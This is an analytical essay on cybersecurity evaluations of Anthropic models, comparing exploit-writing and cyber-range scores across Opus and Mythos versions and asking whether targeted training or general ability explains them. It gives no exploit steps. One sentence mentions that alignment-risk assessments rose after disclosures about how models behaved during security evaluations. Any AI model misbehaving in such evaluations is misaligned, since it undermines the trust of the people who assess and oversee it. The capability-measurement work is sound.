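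In *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz read Anthropic's published test results as showing that Opus 4.7's security skills were similar to those of Opus 4.6. If coding and security skills normally rise together, Anthropic's effort to limit security skills may have had some effect. But the upgrade may also have been too small to make much difference in security. To show that the effort worked, Anthropic would need an otherwise identical model trained without it, and it has not described one.

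At least one result suggests that Opus 4.7 could do something its predecessors could not. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's tests of its recent models on 12 smart contracts, which are programs that hold and move digital money. The contracts' vulnerabilities were all reported after the models' training data ended. Only Mythos Preview exploited all 12 contracts. On one contract, Opus 4.7 was the only other model to succeed. Each model had only eight attempts, so this evidence is weak.

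### Opus 5, without deliberate security training

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 in July 2026. Its *System Card* (2026) for the model says the company "did not deliberately train Claude Opus 5 on cybersecurity tasks" and that any security skill likely comes from general improvements. This rules out more than the sentence about Mythos Preview does, because it concerns the tasks themselves as well as the purpose of the training. The word "deliberately" still allows for security tasks that were included by accident.

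Anthropic gives a similar account of Claude Sonnet 5, a weaker model, saying that it is not optimised for security and that its skills likely emerge from general capabilities "rather than targeted training". But in a test on 41 known vulnerabilities in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine, Opus 5 produced 99 complete exploits over repeated trials and Sonnet 5 produced none. Opus 5 also completed 33.7% of attempts at simulated multi-stage operations, compared with 3.3% for Sonnet 5. The evaluation firm Irregular wrote these simulations from scratch and keeps them private, so memorised solutions are unlikely to explain the difference there.

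The absence of targeted security training therefore did not predict whether a model would score near zero or produce dozens of exploits. The models' general ability was a much better predictor. Anthropic did not argue that Opus 5 lacked the ability because it lacked the training. It gave Opus 5 safeguards similar to those on its strongest generally available model, and ran these capability tests with the safeguards off so that a low score would not just reflect refusals.

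Opus 5 was still weaker than Claude Mythos 5 in most of the tests. Mythos 5 produced 132 complete exploits on the 41 Chrome vulnerabilities, compared with 99 for Opus 5 and two for Claude Opus 4.8, the model that Opus 5 replaced. Anthropic (2026) released Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 as two configurations of the same model. Fable 5 is for general use and has extra safeguards that block high-risk tasks.

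### Finishing the 32-step range

The UK institute tested an early version of Opus 5 on The Last Ones. It reported that the model solved the range from start to finish in 8 of 10 attempts, and Anthropic reproduces its findings word for word. The table compares this result with two for Mythos Preview. Cooling Tower, another of the institute's ranges, simulates an attack on an industrial control system.

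| Model version | The Last Ones | Cooling Tower |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, first test | 3 of 10 | Not solved |
| Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Opus 5, early checkpoint | 8 of 10 | Not solved |

The second row comes from a May 2026 post by the institute, quoted in Shah (2026), *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. The rise from 3 to 6 probably came from testing a different version of the model, not from progress after the launch. Epoch AI attributes the same Cooling Tower result to the version Anthropic gave its partners on April 7, and explains that some earlier tests used an internal checkpoint. Shah, however, describes the model as having apparently gained new capabilities since its launch.

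The order in the first column is also less meaningful than it looks. If Opus 5 and the newer Mythos Preview were equally good, their 14 successes would split at least as unevenly as 8 and 6 about 63% of the time by chance. For 8 and 3, the figure is about 7%. The institute describes Opus 5 as comparable to Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 on this range.

The models did not rank in the same order on all three ranges. On Doing Life, a newer range with some basic defences, Opus 5 reached step 22 of 23, further than any previous model, but it was less consistent in the later stages and completed fewer steps on average than Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview. On Cooling Tower, it completed more steps on average than Mythos 5 but fewer than Mythos Preview.

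The institute allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt when testing both Opus 5 and Mythos Preview, so the budget probably doesn't explain their scores. It can distort comparisons with older models, some of which were mostly run with a limit of 10 million tokens. Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the higher limit, so its failures don't show what it could do with a larger budget.

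The ranges are easier than most real networks because they are small, nobody defends them, and setting off an alarm has no consequences. The model also starts with network access and a stated objective. The institute concludes that Opus 5 could attack small organisations with weak security once it had such access, which is a much narrower claim than being able to break into any company. Separately, Anthropic raised its assessment of alignment risk from very low to low after disclosures in 2026 about how models had behaved in security evaluations.

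### How far does general ability explain the scores?

If models that do well on one test tend to do well on all of them, a single measure of general ability might explain most of the variation in security scores. The remaining variation would be a better place to look for the effects of specific training.

Item response theory, a method from educational testing, estimates such a number by fitting many test scores at once. In a common version,

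log odds of success = a × (C − D)

where C is the model's ability, D is the difficulty of the test, and a measures how sharply the test separates strong models from weak ones. With a at 1, a model one unit above a test's difficulty should succeed about 73% of the time.

Anthropic tracks its models with its own version of an Epoch AI index built in this way. In *Claude Mythos #3*, thezvi points out that the scores followed a clear trend until Mythos Preview rose above it. Anthropic also describes a "striking leap" on many benchmarks in the abstract of its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview. This supports Anthropic's account, since we would expect a model with unusually high general ability to be unusually good at security too.

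Epoch AI built a separate index from about fifteen security benchmarks. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend on it (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). We can't tell from the published results how much of Mythos Preview's lead was specific to security. That would require subtracting its lead in general ability, measured over the same period and against the same models, but the two indices use different benchmarks and trends.

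The scores for Opus 5 allow a more direct check. On any one test, the difference in log odds between two models is a times the difference in their abilities. We can therefore ask what share of the gap between Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 was closed by Opus 5:

share = (C for Opus 5 − C for Opus 4.8) / (C for Mythos 5 − C for Opus 4.8)

Both a and D have dropped out. If one general ability explained everything, the share would be the same on every test, apart from measurement error.

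The three models' success rates at producing working exploits in Firefox were 8.8%, 52.4% and 88.4%. In log odds these are −2.34, 0.10 and 2.03, so Opus 5, with the middle score, closed 2.44 of the 4.37 units between the lowest and highest scores, or 56%. The table gives the same calculation for four measures from Anthropic's results.

| Measure | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 | Share of gap closed |
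|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any progress on open-source programs | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80% | 98% |
| At least partial progress in Firefox | 68.8% | 87.2% | 90.0% | 80% |
| Working exploit in Firefox | 8.8% | 52.4% | 88.4% | 56% |
| Multi-stage operations | 24.4% | 33.7% | 47.0% | 45% |

Opus 5 nearly matched Mythos 5 at triggering faults but was well behind at turning them into working exploits. Anthropic describes the same pattern. This fits the idea that skills transfer best to tasks that overlap with what a model has practised, because ordinary debugging involves a lot of practice at finding faults and much less at exploiting them. Coding was also among the areas where Opus 5 improved most over Opus 4.8.

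The exact shares are not very reliable, however. Opus 5 and Mythos 5 may have scored the same on the first measure because both had found nearly everything the test allowed them to find. The last row covers only nine scenarios, and the choice of scenarios greatly affects the score. Epoch AI lists 36.7% for Mythos 5 on the same benchmark, using figures from the model's launch, whereas Anthropic later reported 47.0% on the nine-scenario subset. Comparing Opus 5's 33.7% with the earlier figure would wrongly suggest that the models were almost equal.

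Even if the gap in exploit-building is real, we can't tell what caused it. Thezvi, in *Claude Opus 5*, attributes it partly to Anthropic's avoidance of relevant training. A difference in general ability doesn't seem to fully explain the gap, since Anthropic reports that Opus 5 matched or beat Mythos 5 on many benchmarks in other subjects. But the models may also differ in size and in much of their other training. To isolate the effect of security training, we would need to compare two versions of Opus 5 that differ only in whether their reinforcement learning included security tasks. Comparing Opus 5 with a security-trained model from another company would tell us even less than comparing it with Mythos 5, because almost everything about the two models could differ.

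The gap is also not evidence against transfer from other training. Opus 5 produced about six times as many working Firefox exploits as Opus 4.8. If Anthropic's account of the training is accurate, that increase did not come from deliberate security practice.

### Exposure without targeted training

The models could still have learned about computer security from general training data. Anthropic trained Opus 5 on public web pages, public and private datasets, and text generated by other models, with a knowledge cutoff of May 2026. Public web pages include manuals, reports of past vulnerabilities and discussions of how people exploited them. Opus 5 must have read a lot of this material unless a filter removed it, which Anthropic does not claim. Its results are therefore evidence about what happens without targeted training, whereas the filtering experiments tested what happens when a subject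 is missing from the training data.

Because of its late cutoff, Opus 5's training data could have included Anthropic's account of Mythos Preview's security work, published in April 2026, and the UK institute's paper describing The Last Ones, which was out by then. A general description of a range is much less useful than its solution, but this possibility weakens the claim that the model had no preparation for the test. If any of the text generated by other models came from one that was good at security, Opus 5 might also have learned some of that model's methods without anyone intending to teach them.

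Outsiders can't check most of this because the training data is private. Anthropic knows best what it did, but a company may not have labelled every task in a very large training run.

The best evidence of a new technique comes from a single exploit by Mythos Preview. Cheng and colleagues quote Seunghyun Lee, one of the two researchers who built the Chrome benchmark, on this exploit. The vulnerability dated from 2023 and already had public exploits, but they worked only some of the time, while Mythos Preview's worked almost every time. Lee had privately discussed the plan the model used with the developer of an earlier exploit, and they had dismissed it as too complex. He writes that the model carried it out "without any publicly available information on this specific exploit technique".

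The only evidence that nobody had published the technique is an expert's statement, and Anthropic's private training data could contain things the public web does not. The model also started from a known vulnerability, and people had already thought of the plan. But if Lee is right, the model could carry out a technique that a search of public documents before the test would not have found.
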